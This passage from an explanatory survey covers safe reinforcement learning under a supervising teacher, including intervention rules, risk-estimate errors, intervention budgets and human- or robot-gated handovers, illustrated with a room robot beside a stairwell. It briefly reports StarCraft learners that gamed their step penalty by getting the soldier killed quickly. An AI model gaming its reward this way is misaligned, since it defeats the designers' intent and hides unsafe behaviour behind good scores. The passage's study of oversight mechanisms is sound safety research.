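Here $P$ is the probability that the teacher would at some point have overridden the comparison policy, with later steps counting for less. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so with a discount factor of 0.99 no policy can collect more than 100 points. If $P$ is 1% for a good policy, the learner may lose up to 2 points, plus $\varepsilon$. If $P$ is 50%, the bound allows a loss of all 100 points and is therefore uninformative.

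Suppose the teacher always stops the room robot on the short route. The guarantee then doesn't limit how much worse the robot can do than that route. But the guarantee holds for comparisons with any policy, including the best one the teacher never interrupts, which here is to take the detour, so a well-trained robot should do about as well as that.

Wendl and colleagues object that SAILR's performance guarantee depends on interventions eventually stopping, and that Wagener and colleagues give no formal conditions under which this happens. The objection seems fair because, although the substitute problem gives the learner a reason to avoid interventions, the theorem assumes that some algorithm will find a nearly optimal policy.

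### How SAILR did in simulation

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots. The first was a point rewarded for moving fast around a circle of radius 5. It had to stay within 2.5 of the centre line, so part of the circle was out of bounds. The point's fallback policy slowed it to a stop. The second was a half-cheetah, a two-legged runner rewarded for forward speed, which had to keep one part of its body between 0.4 and 1 units above the ground.

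They compared SAILR with three methods:

- CPO restricts each policy update so as to respect a limit on expected violations.
- PDO adjusts a penalty for violations as training goes on.
- CSC adds a learned risk estimate to PDO and uses it to filter out dangerous actions.

On the point robot, all three versions of SAILR beat the other methods on reward, safety after training and violations during training, over ten runs each. On the half-cheetah, over eight runs, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer training violations than the others and earned about as much reward as CPO.

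The theorem explains only some of these encouraging results. The threshold was 0 for the point robot when it had a model, 0.08 when it used a neural network, and 0.2 for the half-cheetah's planner. At the discount factor of 0.99 used throughout, thresholds of 0.08 and 0.2 add 8 and 20 to the bound. SAILR was far safer in these tests than the theorem guarantees.

The tests also do not isolate the effect of the advantage rule. Unlike the methods it beat, SAILR had a ready-made fallback policy and either a model of the robot or a network trained on 10 million sampled points. A cleaner test would change only the rule and keep the fallback policy and risk estimate fixed.

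One of the half-cheetah versions used a simpler check, which tested only whether the next step would take the body part out of a slightly narrowed height range. It allowed no violations during training, but the learner was consistently unsafe once the check was removed. Wagener and colleagues think the check sometimes blocked every available action, the same flaw as in their tiny example. Versions that planned 16 steps ahead produced learners that stayed safe on their own.

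The results also depended heavily on a safety margin. In the main tests, the estimated cost began to rise before the robot reached the boundary, starting 0.5 units away for the point robot. When the researchers removed this margin and counted actual violations alone, only the version of SAILR with an accurate model stayed safe and earned high rewards. When the model gave the robot half its true mass, removing the margin caused violations to mount and learning to become unstable. Restoring the margin largely fixed both problems.

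### Judging an action by its expected return

A teacher can also step in because it would have acted differently. EGPO, an earlier method for training driving policies, replaces the learner's action when the teacher would have been unlikely to choose it. This is reasonable if the teacher is excellent, but it means the learner can never do much better than the teacher, even when the teacher is merely competent.

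*Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car stuck behind a slower one. The learner tries to overtake, but the cautious teacher would keep following. If the teacher takes control whenever the two disagree, the car never gets past.

Their algorithm, TS2C, steps in only when the learner's behaviour would lead to a worse result:

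$$V^{T}(s)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{learner}}\big[Q^{T}(s,a)\big]>\tau$$

$V^{T}(s)$ is the return the teacher expects if it drives from state $s$, $Q^{T}(s,a)$ is the return it expects if the learner first takes action $a$ and the teacher then drives, and $\tau$ is a threshold. The rule has the same form as SAILR's, but uses lost reward instead of added risk and the teacher instead of the fallback policy. The teacher allows overtaking if it expects a good return.

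Xue and colleagues prove that the combined return of teacher and learner falls short of the teacher's return by at most $(1-\beta)\tau/(1-\gamma)$, where $\beta$ is a weighted rate of intervention. There is no matching upper limit, so the pair can do better than the teacher. Under the disagreement rule, the difference from the teacher's return is limited in both directions, and the limits grow with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ instead of $1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, these factors are 10,000 and 100, respectively.

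The researchers tested TS2C in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with 100 training scenes and 50 new ones for testing. The teachers were driving policies of high, medium and low skill, saved at different stages of ordinary training. TS2C converged within 200,000 steps with all three and outperformed the medium and low teachers. Neither EGPO nor Importance Advising, which steps in where the choice of action matters most, clearly outperformed those two teachers. TS2C also had fewer crashes and lane departures during training than either method. The researchers set TS2C's thresholds to keep interventions below 5% of steps on average, while EGPO's intervention rate stayed high.

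TS2C beat SAC, a standard algorithm without a teacher, on three simulated movement tasks. But EGPO did best on the simplest of them, a pendulum with only one thing to control. Xue and colleagues suggest that the teacher's action in that task was already close to the best one, so copying it did no harm. All the driving results come from four runs per method.

*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) has since reported a similar outcome with a teacher policy from a different environment. The trained learner earned more reward than the teacher at a lower average safety cost, and it needed far fewer interventions during training than an EGPO-style method.

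A rule based on return is a poor fit for a teacher that should prevent only damage. In the room, the first step of the short route is worth 14, the first step of the detour 10 and a fall −100. TS2C used a threshold of 1.2 for driving. At that setting, a teacher that knew the short route would stop the robot from taking the detour, even though the detour is only slower. To allow the detour, the engineers must raise the threshold $\tau$ to at least 4. But a fall scores 114 points less than the short route, so a threshold of 4 also allows an action with a 3.5% chance of a fall. Scoring a fall as −1,000 cuts this to about 0.4%. The penalty the engineers choose for a fall therefore determines how much danger the teacher will accept in return for speed.

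Xue and colleagues offer a version of their method that subtracts a weighted safety cost from the reward. Its limit on damage involves the same trade-off between reward and safety, because the limit loosens as the learner's return rises above the teacher's.

The method also needs a good estimate of the teacher's returns. Before the learner starts, the teacher therefore drives for 50,000 steps with random noise added to its actions. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real road it would need its own safety system.

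### When the risk estimate is wrong

Every rule so far depends on the accuracy of its estimates. Shithil and Liu measured how often learned risk estimates are wrong on three robot tasks: removing the middle block from a stack, carrying a nut to a peg, and plugging in a USB connector with a real arm. They tested each estimate in familiar and changed conditions, for example with stray objects in view or a cable in a new position. The table gives misses as a share of unsafe runs and false alarms as a share of safe runs. SEVI, their own method, also steps in when there is little evidence for its network's estimate.

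| Task and conditions | Ordinary estimate: misses | Ordinary estimate: false alarms | SEVI: misses | SEVI: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, familiar | 23% | 7% | 8% | 6% |
| Blocks, changed | 39% | 29% | 27% | 12% |
| Nut, familiar | 77% | 19% | 34% | 17% |
| Nut, changed | 62% | 41% | 52% | 17% |
| USB, familiar | 42% | 19% | 18% | 14% |
| USB, changed | 49% | 35% | 43% | 9% |

An ordinary risk estimate missed about half of the unsafe USB runs in changed conditions, but even imperfect estimates made training safer. In three-hour training sessions with the real arm, the learner caused an average of 56 unsafe events without protection, 35 with an ordinary risk limit, and 15 with SEVI. Both methods used the same fallback policy, so the difference came from the estimate and the test applied to it. Fifteen events would still be far too many if each one broke something, but the count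 also includes forbidden contacts and excessive force.

Lowering the limit reduces misses but causes more false alarms. *DUGM-R* accepts a limit only if it catches at least 90% of dangerous cases, raises false alarms in at most 25% of harmless ones, and gives at least half a second's warning on average. When danger is rare, a teacher can meet these standards and still intervene mostly on harmless moves. Suppose the room robot makes 10,000 moves, of which 100 are dangerous. A teacher that just meets the first two standards stops 90 dangerous moves and 2,475 harmless ones, or about 27 harmless moves for every dangerous one.

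The risk limit may not correspond to a real probability of damage. Shithil and Liu set limits between 0.44 and 0.65 by trying them on 100 recorded runs, half of them failures. Read as a probability, a limit of 0.65 would allow an action with a 60% chance of damage. *DUGM-R* treats its estimate as an uncalibrated score, which is probably the safest way to read any learned risk until someone has checked it against real outcomes.

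Errors in the risk estimates affect the two rules differently. If all the estimates are 0.03 too low, the risk limit allows actions it should have stopped, but the advantage rule is unaffected because subtracting one risk from the other cancels the error. But if the estimate for the action is 0.03 too low and the estimate for the fallback policy is 0.03 too high, the difference is wrong by 0.06, which is more than the threshold in the three-state example. Wagener and colleagues guarded against this by training two networks to estimate each risk and subtracting the lower estimate for the fallback policy from the higher estimate for the action.

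A formal guarantee requires very accurate estimates. At a discount factor of 0.99, an error of $\delta$ in SAILR's estimate can add $1.99\,\delta/0.01$, or 199 times the error, to the bound on damage. To keep that contribution below 0.05, every estimate must be right to within about 0.00025. *ProSh* (2025), which also shields a learner with a learned risk estimate, has a similar bound, in which the error is multiplied by 99. *ProSh* notes that the error disappears in the long run if a table-based learner explores enough, but a robot beside a stairwell would have to go down it to explore enough.

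A learned estimate of danger therefore needs examples of damage, just as the learner it protects does. Shithil and Liu used recorded failures, and Wagener and colleagues used simulated ones. An easier option for the room robot's engineers is to leave the boards over the stairwell, drive the robot across them on purpose, and record every crossing as a fall.

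## Spending a limited number of interventions

The rules so far let the teacher stop every action that looks dangerous enough. But a supervisor with other duties may have time for only 20 interventions a day, and a company that pays for each call to a large model may cap the calls. Each intervention then leaves the teacher with one fewer for later.

Researchers first studied this problem using advice meant to speed up learning. Much of what they found also applies to preventing damage, but their best-known measure of when help matters does not.

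### Four ways to spend an advice budget

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, had a trained agent teach a new one. The teacher observes every state the learner reaches and can tell it, up to $n$ times, which action the teacher would take there. The learner takes that action and learns from the result as if it had chosen the action while exploring. The teacher has no access to the learner's internal workings, so the two may use different algorithms and perceive the task differently.

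The researchers limited advice for several reasons. They hoped to eventually teach humans, who have limited patience, and some settings restrict communication. Too much advice can also hinder learning. In *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020), a larger advice budget made performance collapse.

Torrey and Taylor compared four procedures:

- Early advising gives advice in the first $n$ states, when the learner knows least.
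- Importance advising saves it for states where the choice of action matters a lot.
- Mistake correcting requires the learner to announce its action first. The teacher gives advice only if the state is important and it would have chosen differently.
- Predictive advising works the same way, but the teacher guesses the learner's action. It uses a classifier that it retrains after each episode on the learner's latest moves.

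They defined the importance of a state as the gap between its best and worst action values, as estimated by the teacher:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

On the square beside the stairwell, the short route is worth 14, the detour 10 and a fall −100, so the importance is 114. In the middle of the floor, a step in the wrong direction wastes two moves, so the importance is about 2. A teacher with a threshold of 50 would therefore advise only at the edge of the stairwell. With a threshold of zero, it would advise in every state until the budget ran out, a strategy called early advising.

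Torrey and Taylor treated mistake correcting as an upper bound because many learners can't announce their actions before acting. A human player couldn't announce every move. This is much less of an obstacle for a robot, since its software can hold each command until the teacher has checked it. Any teacher that intervenes on proposed actions already works this way.

### Results in Pac-Man and Mountain Car

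The main tests used Pac-Man, with a limit of 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of moves in one well-played game. The learners trained for 1,000 games. Basic agents used 16 simple features of the game and levelled off at about 2,600 points a game. Advanced agents used seven carefully designed features and reached about 3,800. Torrey and Taylor averaged at least 30 runs for each procedure and compared the areas under the learning curves.

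When basic agents taught basic agents, all four procedures beat no advice. Importance advising beat early advising, and the two procedures aimed at mistakes, mistake correcting and predictive advising, beat both. Every difference was statistically significant except the one between those last two. When advanced agents taught advanced agents, early advising did no better than no advice, but every other difference was significant.

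Predictive advising depends on how accurately the teacher predicts the learner's actions. The teacher was correct 79% of the time in the basic pairing and 86% in the advanced one. With an advanced teacher and a basic learner, accuracy fell to 61%, and predictive advising did slightly worse than importance advising.

In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The teacher could give advice 100 times, again fewer than the number of moves in one good run. It guessed between 44% and 59% of actions correctly, compared with 33% expected by chance. Mistake correcting and importance advising tended to have small advantages. Predictive advising did not differ significantly from early advising in three of the four pairings reported.

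The best thresholds spread the advice over very different periods. Basic Pac-Man learners did best when they got most of the advice within 10 games. Advanced learners with advanced teachers did best when importance advising spread it over 20 games, predictive advising over 60 and mistake correcting over 100. In Mountain Car, the best teachers finished advising within about 10 to 20 episodes.

Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each teacher and reported the most effective one. Early advising has no threshold to tune, so the comparison somewhat favours the other procedures. An engineer can't train a real robot ten times to find the right threshold, at least if each attempt might wreck it.

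A teacher doesn't have to be better than its learner to help it. Basic teachers helped advanced learners by correcting their mistakes, whether the learners announced their intended actions or the teachers predicted them, and the learners then overtook their teachers. Early advising and importance advising made no significant difference when basic teachers advised advanced learners.

All these results concern the speed of learning. Torrey and Taylor did not count damage, such as how often a ghost caught Pac-Man. *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games* (Taylor, Carboni and colleagues, 2014) shows why rewards can be a poor sign of safety, if a soldier's death counts as damage. In its version of the war game StarCraft, a soldier had to shoot an enemy from behind a barrier and lost 0.3 points with every step. Learners with a poor teacher and 50 pieces of advice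 raised their scores by learning to get the soldier killed quickly, because a quick death lost them about 15 points and wandering until the time limit lost them 300.

### An important state may not need an intervention

Suppose a state offers three actions, worth 10, 9 and −90. Its importance is 100 whatever the learner means to do.

| Value of the intended action | Importance of the state | A mistake? | Gain from switching to the best action |
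|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | No | 0 |
| 9 | 100 | Yes | 1 |
| −90 | 100 | Yes | 100 |

A learner that intends the action worth 9 is in an important state and counts as mistaken, so mistake correcting uses an intervention to gain one point. It treats the action worth −90 the same way. Correcting the action worth 9 does little harm if the aim is to teach, since the learner finds out which action is best, but it wastes an intervention if the aim is to prevent damage.

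Such a teacher should compare the intended action $a$ with the action $b$ that would replace it:

$$G(s,a)=Q(s,b)-Q(s,a)$$

This is the advantage rule with risk in place of reward. The gain $G$ can never exceed the importance $I$, because the replacement is at most as good as the best action and the intended action is at least as good as the worst. If the values are accurate, a teacher can therefore ignore unimportant states, but in important ones it must still check what the learner is about to do.

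This difference determines how long a budget lasts. While exploring, the room robot has a 2.5% chance of rolling over the edge on each visit to the square beside the stairwell. A teacher that uses importance advising spends a budget of 20 interventions on the first 20 visits, preventing an average of half a fall. The teacher can then no longer intervene, and the robot has an 87% chance of falling during the next 80 visits. Mistake correcting would also waste an intervention whenever the robot chose the detour. A teacher that intervenes only when the gain is at least 50 does so about once every 40 visits, so its 20 interventions last for about 800 visits.

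Taylor and colleagues tried two other measures of importance, the variance of the action values and their average distance from the mean. Neither did significantly better than the original in Pac-Man. Both depend on the state but not on the intended action, so they would have the same weakness at the stairs.

### Learning when to advise

Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that a teacher with a fixed threshold may also use its whole budget on early states that barely pass, leaving none for more important states later. Their example is a robot that must avoid a damaging square in a grid while an operator can take control only a limited number of times.

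Their solution, Q-Teaching, trains the teacher by reinforcement learning too. At each step the teacher either advises or stays silent, and it learns an action value for each choice. Its state includes the remaining budget and the learner's progress as well as the learner's situation. Silence earns nothing, while advice earns

$$r_T=Q(s,a^*)-Q(s,\hat a)$$

where $a^*$ is the advised action. In one version $\hat a$ is the action the learner intends, so the teacher earns the gain from changing it. In the other $\hat a$ is the worst action available, which makes the reward equal to importance and allows the teacher to work without knowing the learner's intention.

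They compared Q-Teaching with the earlier procedures and with an older learned method by Zimmer and colleagues that rewards the teacher when the learner does well. The table gives average Pac-Man scores over 1,000 training games and 30 runs.

| Method | Knows the intended action? | Basic learner | Advanced learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmer's method | Yes | 2,145 | 3,218 |
| Q-Teaching (worst action) | Yes | 2,103 | 3,235 |
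| Mistake correcting | Yes | 2,086 | 3,430 |
| Q-Teaching (intended action) | Yes | 2,062 | 3,222 |
| Q-Teaching (worst action) | No | 2,048 | 3,116 |
| Importance advising | No | 2,027 | 3,162 |
| Early advising | No | 1,910 | 3,113 |
| No advice | n/a | 1,485 | 3,080 |

With basic learners, both Zimmer's method and Q-Teaching could beat mistake correcting, but with advanced learners a well-tuned mistake corrector was significantly better than every learned policy. The version of Q-Teaching closest to a damage-prevention rule, which rewards advice for its gain over the learner's intended action, did no better than the version that measures gain over the worst action. Fachantidis and colleagues attribute this to its shifting reward, since the same advice earns a smaller reward once the learner has improved.

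Learned policies also need many learners to practise on. Each one in this comparison trained for 500 sessions. Zimmer's method needed all 1,000 games of each session, or 500,000 in total. Q-Teaching could end a session when the budget ran out, so it needed only about 9,000 to 21,000 games. Even that is far too many for a real robot that might fall down the stairs in any of them. The teacher would have to train in a simulator, and its decisions about when to step in would be only as good as the simulated learner.

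### Choosing the teacher

Fachantidis and colleagues found that the agents that perform a task best are not always the best teachers. They trained six Pac-Man agents that differed mainly in how they valued distant rewards. The best player averaged 3,634 points, and the worst, which maximised its average reward per step, averaged 2,493. Each agent then advised a range of learners on every fourth move until it had given 1,000 pieces of advice. The best teacher had scored only 2,608 points as a player. The worst player improved every learner and taught almost as well as the best teacher.

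These two teachers had the steadiest scores, with standard deviations equal to 28% of their averages, compared with 33% to 48% for the others. In a second test with 30 teachers trained in the same way, steadier scores again went with better teaching, but the correlation was only 0.3. The correlation between average score and teaching quality was similar in size and just missed statistical significance. These results are a reason to check a teacher's consistency, but they give little reason to prefer a teacher that plays badly.

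Their explanation applies directly to interventions. A teacher's action values assume that the teacher will keep acting, but the learner takes over again after the advice. As with risk estimates, it matters who controls the robot next, so the replacement action in a brief intervention has to be safe given that the learner will act afterwards.

Zhan, Bou Ammar and Taylor (2016), in *Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings*, worked out what an imperfect teacher costs. Their learner mixes the teacher's policy with its own and gradually relies on the teacher less. Its regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy, has a bound proportional to

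$$1-\beta+\rho\beta$$

where $\beta$ is the smallest weight the teacher has in any round, and $\rho$ is the teacher's regret divided by that of the learner on its own. With $\beta$ at 0.5, a perfect teacher ($\rho=0$) halves the bound, and one that is twice as bad as the learner ($\rho=2$) raises it by half.

The bound guarantees little improvement if the teacher withdraws almost completely. In the experiments, the teacher's weight halved each round for ten rounds and ended at about 0.1%, so even a perfect teacher improves the bound by only that much. The teachers affected learning much more than the bound suggests. The learner matched the best policy from the start when its teacher was perfect. Teachers that chose at random or deliberately recommended the worst action made it learn more slowly than it would have alone, but it still reached optimal behaviour.

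That last result is reassuring only if mistakes are reversible. Like most theorists, Zhan and colleagues assume they are. Under that assumption, bad advice can waste time but can't do permanent damage.

### One long intervention or several short ones

A budget may limit either the number of times the teacher steps in or the teacher's total effort. These limits lead to different choices about how long each intervention should last.

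Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, found that very short interventions can waste a limited intervention budget. Their learners were language models doing household tasks in a text-based simulation, and help came from a stronger model or from extra computation. The first rule they tried requested help whenever the estimated chance of success fell too low. One step of help raised the estimate, but it fell again when the weaker model took over, so the rule kept requesting help while the model stayed in trouble.

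Their solution counts the later interventions that each decision will lead to. The model gets help only if

$$\frac{\Delta p}{\Delta M}>r$$

where $\Delta p$ is the increase in the chance of success, $\Delta M$ is the increase in the expected number of interventions from now on, and $r$ is a price. A program raises or lowers the price until the expected use fits the budget. It can do this in minutes from data collected once, without asking for more help. With about one intervention per task, the resulting system performed comparably to one that had help at every step, which took about eight.

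For the room robot, $\Delta p$ would be the reduction in the chance of damage. Suppose braking for one move cuts the risk of a fall by 30 percentage points but leaves the robot facing the stairs, so the teacher will probably have to brake five more times. Over six interventions, the reduction is only 5 points per intervention. Backing the robot away and turning it round might achieve the same reduction with a single, longer intervention.

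*PIVOT* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared long and short interventions that used the same total amount of teacher writing. The learner was a small language model solving logic puzzles. In some attempts, a stronger model acted as the teacher, taking over partway through the written reasoning and then handing back control. The learner also trained to imitate what the teacher wrote. The teacher could write about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) per puzzle, and the researchers tested three ways of dividing them. The table gives the learner's average accuracy after training.

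| Division of the teacher's budget | Survo | Minesweeper | Kakurasu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 interventions of 4,000 tokens | 50.7% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| 4 interventions of 2,000 tokens | 43.5% | 17.9% | 1.8% |
| 8 interventions of 1,000 tokens | 33.5% | 15.2% | 0.9% |

Fewer, longer interventions did better in all three games. Yang and colleagues suggest that a short intervention may end before the teacher has developed its reasoning far enough for the learner to continue.

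The timing of the intervention also affected accuracy. In Minesweeper, accuracy was 14.8% when the teacher wrote the opening, 19.3% when it stepped in after 512 tokens and 12.5% after 2,048. A late intervention often left the learner too little room to finish its answer.

One Survo puzzle shows why the state at the handover matters. When the teacher wrote the opening, it had filled two of the ten cells by the end of its turn, and the learner failed all four attempts to finish the puzzle. When the teacher continued from the learner's first 512 tokens instead, it filled all ten cells, and the learner succeeded every time.

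PIVOT was built to improve puzzle-solving, and a wrong answer in Survo harms nobody, so the figures don't show how long a robot's teacher should keep control. But they are consistent with what Min and colleagues found. A teacher with few interventions should probably keep control until the learner can continue safely, since a longer intervention uses no more of a budget that counts only the number of interventions.

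### Help that comes after a failure

Another way to save effort is to wait until the learner has failed. *When and What to Teach* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to web agents, which are language models that do tasks on websites by clicking and typing. A small model tries each task alone. If it fails, the system may call on a larger model to demonstrate the task, and the small model then trains on the difference between the two attempts.

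The larger model, acting as teacher, often fails as well, which wastes the call. The system keeps a record of which past failures the teacher managed to solve. When a new failure resembles ones the teacher couldn't solve, the system doesn't call the teacher. It also trims each demonstration to the steps the learner can gain the most from.

Across two benchmarks and two training methods, the full system cut calls to the teacher by 22.6% and training computation by 52.1% on average. The number of tasks solved at the first attempt fell slightly in three of the four comparisons, from 44.5 to 40.5 out of 125, from 41 to 39 out of 150 and from 50 to 46 out of 150. It rose in the fourth, from 37.5 to 40.5 out of 125.

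This kind of help cannot prevent damage, because it starts only after the attempt is over. If a web agent has emailed a confidential file to the wrong person, demonstrating the correct procedure won't undo that. The method suits failures that do little harm, and Zhang and colleagues tested it on simulated websites. Their check on whether the teacher can help is still useful for a teacher that steps in before the damage occurs. If the room robot is already sliding and braking would barely help, the teacher should save its limited interventions.

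### When the budget runs out before the danger comes

Early advising in Pac-Man used up its budget in about two games. A teacher that used up its interventions this way could not intervene if the room robot first discovered the stairs on its third trip. Danger may well come late in training, because a robot that has learned to move faster and further reaches places it could not reach before.

False alarms can use up a budget even when danger is spread evenly. The teacher that barely met the standards of *DUGM-R* stopped 2,565 of the robot's 10,000 moves, and only 90 of those were dangerous. With a budget of 500 interventions, it would run out after about 1,950 moves, having stopped about 18 of the 100 dangerous moves instead of 90. If its false-alarm rate were 2.5% instead of 25%, it would need only about 340 interventions for all 10,000 moves, which is within the budget.

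To keep a reserve, the teacher has to weigh the damage it can prevent now against the damage it may need to prevent later. Let $L_k$ be the chance of later damage with $k$ interventions left. Stepping in now is worthwhile, roughly, if

$$\text{risk removed now}\;>\;L_{k-1}-L_k$$

Suppose the teacher has one intervention left and the robot proposes a move with a 10% risk of a fall. There is a 50% chance that the robot will later propose a move with an 80% risk. If the teacher steps in now, the later risk is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. If the teacher waits, the robot has a 10% risk of falling now, and the teacher can still block the later move. Waiting is clearly better, but it means knowingly allowing a dangerous move, which the robot's owner may find hard to accept if the robot falls.

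The difficulty is knowing $L_k$. In *Timing is Everything*, Mguni, Sootla and colleagues (2022) give a method for learning such trade-offs when an agent can act only a limited number of times. They make the remaining budget part of the state, so the agent learns separate values for standing at the edge with 20 interventions left and with one. They prove that a form of Q-learning finds the best policy and stays within the budget. A teacher could use the method by treating an intervention as an action and silence as doing nothing. However, the proof assumes that the environment follows fixed rules, and the teacher's environment includes a learner whose behavior changes as it improves.

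A penalty for each intervention, like the one Min and colleagues used, is easier to set, but it controls only the expected number of interventions, and an unlucky run may need more. A simpler option is to divide the budget by day and raise the threshold for intervening as each day's share runs down. If the threshold is too high, interventions go unused. Taylor and colleagues found that this slowed learning in Pac-Man almost to the pace of a learner without a teacher. When the aim is to prevent damage, unused interventions are a problem only if the teacher saved them by allowing something dangerous.

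A program can also reuse the teacher's advice in similar states without using more of the budget. *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (2021) belongs to a line of work in which the program does this by learning to imitate the teacher from advice already given.

Whichever rule they choose, the room robot's engineers have to decide what the robot does when the teacher has no interventions left. It can carry on alone, with no teacher to prevent damage until the next day, or it can brake and wait until then, which only slows its learning.

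## Deciding who notices the danger

Rules for spending a budget reduce how often the teacher intervenes, but the teacher still has to watch the learner. The learner can take over some of the watching by asking for help, but only for dangers it can detect.

Suppose the room robot faces three hazards. The first is the open stairwell, which its downward-facing sensor can detect. The second is a freshly mopped patch of floor. The supervisor saw a cleaner mop it, but the robot's sensors can't distinguish it from dry floor. The third is a floorboard that is rotten underneath, which nobody knows about. The table compares three ways of dividing the work.

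| Arrangement | Who pays attention | What it can catch | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher watches | The teacher, at every step | The stairwell and the wet floor | The rotten board, and anything that happens too fast or while the teacher looks away |
| The learner asks | The learner at every step, the teacher when called | The stairwell | The wet floor, the rotten board, and any danger the learner misjudges |
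| The learner calls and the teacher decides | The learner at every step, the teacher when called | The stairwell, with fewer needless interventions | Mostly the same as when the learner asks |

Sharing the job improves the decision to intervene, but it does little for dangers the learner never reports.

### A person who watches and takes over

Roboticists call an arrangement "human-gated" if a person decides when to take control. The standard example comes from imitation learning, in which the learner copies a teacher's actions instead of maximising a reward. An earlier imitation method, DAgger, asked an expert to name the correct action in every state while the learner did much of the driving. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues argued in *HG-DAgger* (2018) that people do this badly because they can't feel the effect of their own steering. In their version, the human takes the wheel when the car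 enters an unsafe state and hands it back once the car is safe. The learner then trains on these recoveries.

The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the learner trained by HG-DAgger never collided or left the road. The DAgger learner collided once and left the road once, and a learner that had only copied recorded driving collided once and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that there was too little driving for these differences to mean much statistically. These counts also come from the trained learners driving on their own, so they don't measure how many crashes the human prevented during training.

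The human's main advantage was being able to see the whole scene, while the learner received only seven numbers describing the car's position, speed and distance from obstacles. The room robot's supervisor would need a similarly full view to notice the wet floor. But Kelly and colleagues warn that their method is unsuitable where the human can't quickly recognise and react to danger.

### Three signs that a learner should ask

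In the 1990s, Jeffery Clouse had a learner ask for advice when its highest and lowest action values were close together, which he took as a sign that it didn't know which action was best. García and Fernández point out that this fails in a maze. Every square connects to its neighbours, so a wrong step does little harm. The true action values are therefore similar everywhere, and even a learner that knows the maze perfectly would appear uncertain.

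The room has the same problem. The best and worst moves differ by about 2 points in the middle of the floor and by 114 beside the stairwell. A fully trained robot that asks for advice when the difference is below 5 would keep asking in the middle of the floor but not beside the stairwell. Not asking there does no harm if the robot has learned to avoid the stairs and isn't exploring at random. But the robot also wouldn't ask if it had wrongly learned that beside the stairwell was an excellent place to be.

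**Distance from known states.** In García and Fernández's method, the learner stores states it has visited safely and compares each new state with the closest of them. If the distance is greater than a threshold $\theta$, the learner treats the new state as risky and follows the teacher's advice. This trigger doesn't require experience of damage, so it could work before the first fall.

A sharp cut-off may act too late, however. Suppose the robot asks only when it is more than three squares from familiar ground, and the stairwell begins just beyond the third square. It will go over the edge without asking. In later work, García and colleagues replaced the cut-off with a graded function, which makes the learner more likely to follow the teacher as the distance $d$ grows. One such function is

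$$p(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(d-\theta)}}$$

With $\theta=3$ and $k=2$, the robot has a 2% chance of asking on the first unfamiliar square, 12% on the second and 50% on the third. The chance that it asks at least once before it reaches the stairwell is 57%. A sharp cut-off of two squares would certainly have triggered a request in time, so the graded function is most useful when engineers don't know how far from familiar ground the danger begins.

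Both versions depend on how the engineers measure distance. If the robot's sensors give the same readings on wet and dry floors, the measured distance between the two is zero.

**Disagreement among several models.** A third approach trains several copies of the learner on different samples of the same data and compares their proposed actions. If five copies propose steering angles of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 degrees, the variance is 2. If they propose −20, −10, 5, 25 and 30 degrees, it is 374, which suggests that the state is unlike anything in the data. EnsembleDAgger hands control to the teacher when the variance exceeds a threshold, but it does not specify what the threshold should be.

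Kelly and colleagues set the threshold by recording the disagreement each time the human took over and averaging the last quarter of these readings. In simulation, the trained learner had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started in states below the threshold and 7.5 when it started in states above it, so disagreement did help to predict danger. But if all five copies propose driving straight at the stairs, the variance is close to zero and the threshold misses the danger.

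### Robots that decide when to hand over control

In "robot-gated" methods, the robot's software determines when to call the human. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced an early one, SafeDAgger. A classifier predicts from the camera image whether the learner's steering will differ from the teacher's by more than a set amount. If so, the teacher drives. In a racing simulator, SafeDAgger needed far fewer answers from the teacher than DAgger did, and its learner completed more laps without crashing.

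SafeDAgger can switch control back and forth rapidly because it uses the same classifier to start and end an intervention. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) shows why this wastes time. If each handover, to the human or back, takes as long as $L$ actions and the human acts 20 times in total, ten short interventions take as long as $20L+20$ actions, while two long ones take $4L+20$. When $L=30$, the totals are 620 and 140.

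LazyDAgger starts an intervention the same way as SafeDAgger, but returns control to the learner only when the difference between the human's actual actions and the learner's falls below a second, stricter threshold. Hoque and colleagues tested both methods on a real robot that had to smooth, align and fold a crumpled cloth. In ten attempts, SafeDAgger switched control 53 times and succeeded twice, while LazyDAgger switched 21 times and succeeded eight times. The human performed 43 actions with LazyDAgger and 34 with SafeDAgger. The robot was no longer learning during this test, so the improvement came only from better handovers.

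Both methods predict how far the learner will depart from the teacher's action, which is a poor measure of danger. A robot arm moving through empty space can take a very different path from the teacher's without harm, while a small error near a person's mouth may matter a great deal. The same group therefore replaced this test in a later method, which Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, describe. The robot asks if a state is novel, as measured by disagreement among several models, or risky, as measured by

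$$\text{risk}(s,a)=1-Q_{\text{success}}(s,a)$$

where $Q_{\text{success}}$ estimates the chance of completing the task, with later success counting for less. This is the risk of failure, which includes getting stuck as well as breaking something.

The user sets how often the robot should ask for help, such as on 1% of steps. The program then sets one threshold for novelty and another for risk, so that only the top 1% of past states exceed each. Because either threshold can trigger a request, the robot can ask nearly twice as often as the user specified. In the main test, novelty triggered requests on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%.

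In this test, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. The table shows the average number of interventions and of human actions per successful training attempt, then the trained robot's success rates without and with human help.

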